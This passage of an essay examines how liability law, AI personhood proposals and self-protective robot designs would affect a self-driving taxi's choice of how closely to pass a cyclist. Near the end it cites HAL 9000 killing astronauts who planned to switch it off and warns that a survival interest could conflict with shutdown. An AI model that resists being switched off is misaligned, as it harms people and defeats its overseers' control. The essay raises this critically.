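In the invented figures for the narrow street, passing close causes 10 serious injuries per million manoeuvres, passing wide causes 11 and waiting causes 3. Suppose that the taxi earns £36 an hour, so that a 20-second wait costs the company 20p (the sums of money are invented too). If n is the number of injuries per million manoeuvres and L is the average payment for each, one manoeuvre costs the company

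$$C = \frac{n \times L}{1{,}000{,}000} + \text{cost of lost time}$$

| | £50,000 per injury | £20,000 per injury |
|---|---|---|
| **Passing close** | 50p | 20p |
| **Passing wide** | 55p | 22p |
| **Waiting** | 35p | 26p |

If the company must pay £50,000 per injury, its cheapest option is for the taxi to wait, but below about £28,600, for example at £20,000, passing close is cheaper. A company that paid nothing would save 20p every time its taxi didn't wait. The number of injured people who claim also matters. If the law awards £50,000 but only half of them claim, the company pays an average of £25,000 per injury and again saves money by passing close.

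The closer of the two passes has the lower figure in both columns because it injures fewer people in total. Like Goodall's formula, a bill for damages doesn't reflect how unevenly the danger is spread.

The example also assumes that one company writes the software and pays for the injuries. If an insurer pays, the company has a financial reason to leave more room only when its premium depends on how its taxis drive. If one firm runs the fleet and another supplies the technology, the cost must be passed on to the supplier before it can affect how much room the taxis leave. So liability can change a standing policy, but only under some payment arrangements.

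### Who pays an injured cyclist

Britain has made it fairly easy for the cyclist to get compensation. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the vehicle's insurer is liable when a self-driving vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. Section 2 of the Act covers damage to an insured person "or any other person", so she needs no connection with the taxi. Under that section, she has to show that the taxi caused the accident, but not that anybody was at fault. Public bodies that don't have to insure their vehicles are liable as owners.

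The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone else who is liable, such as a manufacturer under product liability law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills' *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act*. The cyclist gets her money without waiting for that claim to be settled. But the insurer doesn't write the software, so the developer's stake comes from the insurer's claim or from a higher premium.

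The Act covers only vehicles on a list that the Transport Secretary publishes, and the insurer pays less if the injured person caused part of the accident. In an invented example, a cyclist without lights who was a quarter responsible for a £40,000 injury might receive £30,000.

The European Union's revised rules make the manufacturer liable first. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states have until that date to change their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The rules treat software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused harm, but no longer has to prove negligence, a Dublin lawyer explains in Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages*. Covered damage includes death,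 injury and medically recognised psychological harm, according to the European Parliament.

The original proposal also lightened victims' burden of proof in certain circumstances and treated a manufacturer's failure to provide software updates as a defect, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. This could help a cyclist show that the taxi's camera software was out of date. It would help her less if the software worked as the developer intended and steered the taxi close to her. She could argue that the taxi should have passed wide, but the developer could reply that a wide pass would have endangered the van driver.

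In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the American law professor David Vladeck described a similar difficulty. In his example, a woman named Mrs Arnold darts in front of a driverless car whose designers have instructed it to avoid hitting people, even if it has to steer into a brick wall. Instead the car brakes gently, which spares its passengers and the car behind but injures her. She would find it hard to prove that a better design existed, because jurors might consider the car's choice sensible.

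Vladeck proposed strict liability, under which makers pay even if nobody can find a fault. He thought people hurt through no fault of their own should get redress, and that makers can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. A fixed rule would also save money on lawyers, and its predictability might encourage innovation. These are good reasons to compensate victims reliably, but none of them depends on liability making the cars drive more carefully.

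Compensating injured people can conflict with giving companies a financial reason to drive safely. Vladeck mentions the American fund, financed by a tax on vaccine sales, for children injured by certain vaccines. A similar fund for robotaxis could pay every injured cyclist promptly. But if every company paid the same levy per mile, a company whose taxis squeezed past cyclists would pay the same rate as one whose taxis waited.

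### What money leaves out

Damages can pay for a new bicycle and replace lost wages, but they can't compensate a cyclist who dies. Under English law, much of the money for a death depends on what the victim's dependants have lost financially. A company may therefore owe less for killing someone who had no dependants than for leaving her in need of lifelong care. A company that considers only what it must pay would then have more reason to prevent the injury than the death.

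Near misses usually cost the company nothing. The British Act and the European directive compensate people for damage that has happened, so a company's taxi can frighten a hundred cyclists without the company owing any of them money, unless one suffers a recognised injury. Most will never report the close pass. If some of them then give up cycling, the company will pay less because there are fewer cyclists to injure, and its lower payments will make the street look safer than it is.

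The law also sets lower compensation for some people's losses. Compensation for lost earnings depends on what the victim would have earned, so a retired cyclist usually receives less of it than a young surgeon with the same injury. Suppose that the average payment is £50,000 in a district of well-paid commuters and £20,000 in a district of pensioners. The company would save money if its cars waited behind cyclists in the first district and passed them closely in the second, and its software could do this without referring to age or income.

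Regulators could correct part of this by charging the company a fixed sum for each serious injury, whoever the victim is, on top of the victim's compensation. They could also give the company a stake in avoiding near misses by charging for every pass that leaves less than a minimum gap, which the taxi's own sensors can measure. But somebody would have to set the charges, and a higher charge for endangering cyclists would work much like giving the risk to cyclists more weight in the planner.

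### A car that insures itself

Vladeck also considered making the car itself liable. The law would treat the car as a person, as it does a corporation, and the injured person would sue it. A group, perhaps the manufacturer, suppliers and buyer, would pay for the insurance, but the car would hold the policy. If the insurance lapsed, a "kill switch" could disable the car.

Vladeck had in mind accidents that nobody can trace to a human mistake. Lawyers normally treat a machine as a tool or agent of the people behind it, but he thought this would become harder to maintain once machines made decisions that their makers had neither ordered nor foreseen. Making the car liable would avoid the fiction that its makers had done something wrong, and would add the owner to those who pay.

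In February 2017 a European Parliament resolution on robotics asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The resolution was not binding, and the directive that the EU adopted in 2024 puts liability on manufacturers and other businesses instead.

Neither version gives the car a reason to be careful. A planner that scores paths by risk and delay won't leave more room because a policy in the car's name costs more. The people who pay the premium might change the planner, but they could have the same financial incentive without the car becoming a legal person. Britain's rule that the insurer pays first already gives the cyclist the main practical benefit, a solvent party who pays without a long search for fault.

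Electronic personality could also shield the people responsible. For example, a group of governments created the International Tin Council and used it to trade tin, and the council borrowed heavily. When the price of tin collapsed in the 1980s, the council couldn't pay. Its creditors sued the governments in the English courts and lost, because their contracts were with the council, which was legally separate from its members.

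A taxi company could exploit the same separation. Suppose each taxi were its own legal person with £20,000 to pay for each injury, and nobody else were liable. The company's costs would then be those in the right-hand column of the table, where passing close is cheapest, even if the cyclist's injury had cost her £500,000. Compulsory insurance would reduce the problem, but a limit on the insurance would still leave the worst-injured people without full compensation. Courts can sometimes look behind an artificial person to the people who control it, but they rarely do.

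Adam Schiavi, a neurocritical care doctor at Johns Hopkins who also works on ethics, calls the danger "responsibility laundering". In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, he argues that a machine can produce an apology but can't truly bear a penalty or repair what it has done. He proposes that a publicly named person should authorise what each AI agent may do and answer for it afterwards. For a fleet of taxis, it seems sensible to name a director as well as holding the company liable, but not instead, since one director couldn't pay for every injury.

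### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed the first such law in 2022, and it also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the law's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. In 2024, Utah forbade its government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI.

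At least nine state legislatures had introduced or enacted such measures by June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). That count includes North Dakota, but Liebman notes that legislators there removed the prohibition before passing the bill in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person". Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

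Tennessee's legislature passed a bill the following month, by 26 votes to 6 in the Senate and 93 to 2 in the House, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June.

Supporters mostly appeal to responsibility. Ohio's sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts must blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Lawmakers and legal experts elsewhere also fear that companies could use AI personhood to escape liability, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. This risk is a good reason to keep makers and operators liable.

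But some of the bills go further. Ohio's would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 469*, and the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* contains a similar declaration. A legislature can't settle by a vote whether a machine feels anything, and it doesn't have to settle that to assign liability, because a state could make the company pay for every injury and leave the question of sentience open.

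The bills also base personhood on what something is, although the law has long used the term more loosely. Liebman describes the leading theory, under which a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, including corporations and ships. He objects that the Idaho and Utah laws exclude AI and animals while leaving corporations as persons. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, which draws on legislative records and conversations with state representatives, reports that the states used genetics to decide what counts as a person. Genetics may explain why legislators would count a human embryo and exclude a robot, but not why they count a company.

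A later legislature can repeal any such law, so The Regulatory Review overstates the matter when it complains that each one closes the question permanently. For now, Vladeck's self-insuring car couldn't exist in Idaho. But an insurer could still pay for injuries that a self-driving car caused, so an Idaho cyclist loses nothing from the ban as long as the state keeps a human or a company liable.

### A machine with something to lose

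A car that holds an insurance policy has only a nominal stake. In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots a physical one. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within limits, a process called homeostasis, and Damasio has long argued that animals sense through their feelings how well they are doing this. He and Man suggested building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect strain and damage to itself and act to stay in good condition. They hoped such machines would behave more flexibly because events would have consequences for them.

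Researchers can write a simple goal of this kind as

$$D(h) = \sum_i (h_i - h_i^*)^2 \qquad\qquad r = D(h_{\text{before}}) - D(h_{\text{after}})$$

where each h is one of the machine's conditions, such as battery charge or damage, and h* is its ideal level. D measures how far the machine is from its ideal state. The reward r is positive when an action brings the machine closer to that state and negative when it moves the machine away.

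Engineers have so far built only modest systems of this kind. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven described neural networks that sorted pictures of handwritten digits and clothes. A network's classifications could raise or lower its own rate of learning, so mistakes could damage its ability to learn. These networks adapted better than ordinary ones when the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture. The result suggests that vulnerability can help a machine cope with change. But the networks had no bodies, and the experiment involved nobody they could harm.

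This kind of goal would favor careful driving to some extent, because collisions damage the taxi. Li and Okhrin's self-protective program, for example, also endangered other people less than their standard version did.

But a bicycle can't do much damage to a two-tonne car. Suppose that hitting the cyclist would raise an undamaged taxi's damage score from 0 to 1, while hitting the van would raise it to 20 (invented figures). Squaring these scores gives losses of 1 and 400. If those were the only risks, the taxi would pass close to the cyclist rather than move out towards the van, even if hitting the cyclist were 300 times as likely as hitting the van. A taxi that tried only to limit damage to itself would be careful around lorries and walls, but much less careful around the people it could hurt most easily.

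Vladeck discusses the more extreme, fictional case of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills astronauts who plan to switch it off. Nobody programmed HAL to value its own survival, but it came to rank that survival above human life. A film is not evidence about real machines, but an engineer who deliberately gives a robot an interest in its own survival should expect that interest to conflict at times with people's safety and with their ability to switch the robot off.

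Man and Damasio knew that feeling good wasn't enough and suggested that robots should also feel empathy, so that another person's suffering would affect them like their own. On the narrow street, this means adding the cyclist's condition to the taxi's goal. Engineers would again have to choose a weight, by deciding how much her broken leg should count against the taxi's dented door. A planner without feelings can use the same weight, so empathy would have to add something more, such as concern for harms nobody had listed. No experiment has yet shown that it does so on a road.

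### If the robot could be harmed

A stake means more when things can go badly for whoever holds it. A taxi with a damage score may protect its bodywork without minding the damage, much as a thermostat keeps a room warm without feeling cold. If a robot could really suffer or lose something that mattered to it, it would be an affected party too.

Damage to the taxi would then count as a harm to the taxi as well as a cost to its owner, so the planner's tables would need another column. Somebody might have to represent the robot, since its owner could gain financially from overworking or scrapping it. Vladeck's kill switch and the Undark essay's proposed absolute right to disable an agent would also need a better justification than convenience, though protecting people would often be enough.

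Even if a robot had interests, it wouldn't follow that it should decide how to pass the cyclist, or that it should have a vote. If every taxi had a vote, a company could outvote the 100 residents of the narrow street by sending 101 taxis. A company could also design its robots' interests to suit itself, for example by building a taxi that found waiting painful and then citing the pain as a reason to pass. A robot's interests could limit how people may treat it without giving it power over them, as animals' interests do under laws against cruelty.

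The evidence would need to be strong. Damage alone is not evidence, since a bicycle can be damaged too. A robot's complaint is weak evidence, because a language model trained on human writing can produce convincing pleas whether or not it feels anything. People's sympathy is no better. In the soda-can experiments, the robot's protests moved many participants even though a hidden operator was controlling it.

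For better evidence of feeling, researchers could look inside the machine for a state that works as pain does in animals. Such a state would draw attention to an injury, change many kinds of behaviour and make the machine give up other goals to avoid it. Researchers would also need to check that nobody had programmed the machine to imitate those signs. A robot built on Man and Damasio's plan would be especially hard to judge, since engineers would have designed it to protect itself. Even if the signs weren't programmed, a sceptic could say that a machine might have such a state and feel nothing. Answering that objection would take a well-supported theory of which physical systems have experiences, and researchers don't yet agree on one.

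Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, describes its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review. Uncertainty about a language model gives no particular reason to think that a self-driving taxi's path planner can suffer. But the same uncertainty would arise if a developer put a language model in the car.

Uncertainty about whether a machine can be hurt is a reason to take simple precautions, such as not building one to feel pain merely to make it drive better. It is a poor reason to put the cyclist at greater risk, since nobody doubts that she can be hurt. Often the same action would protect both. If the taxi waits until the van has gone by, the cyclist avoids a broken leg and the taxi avoids a dented door.
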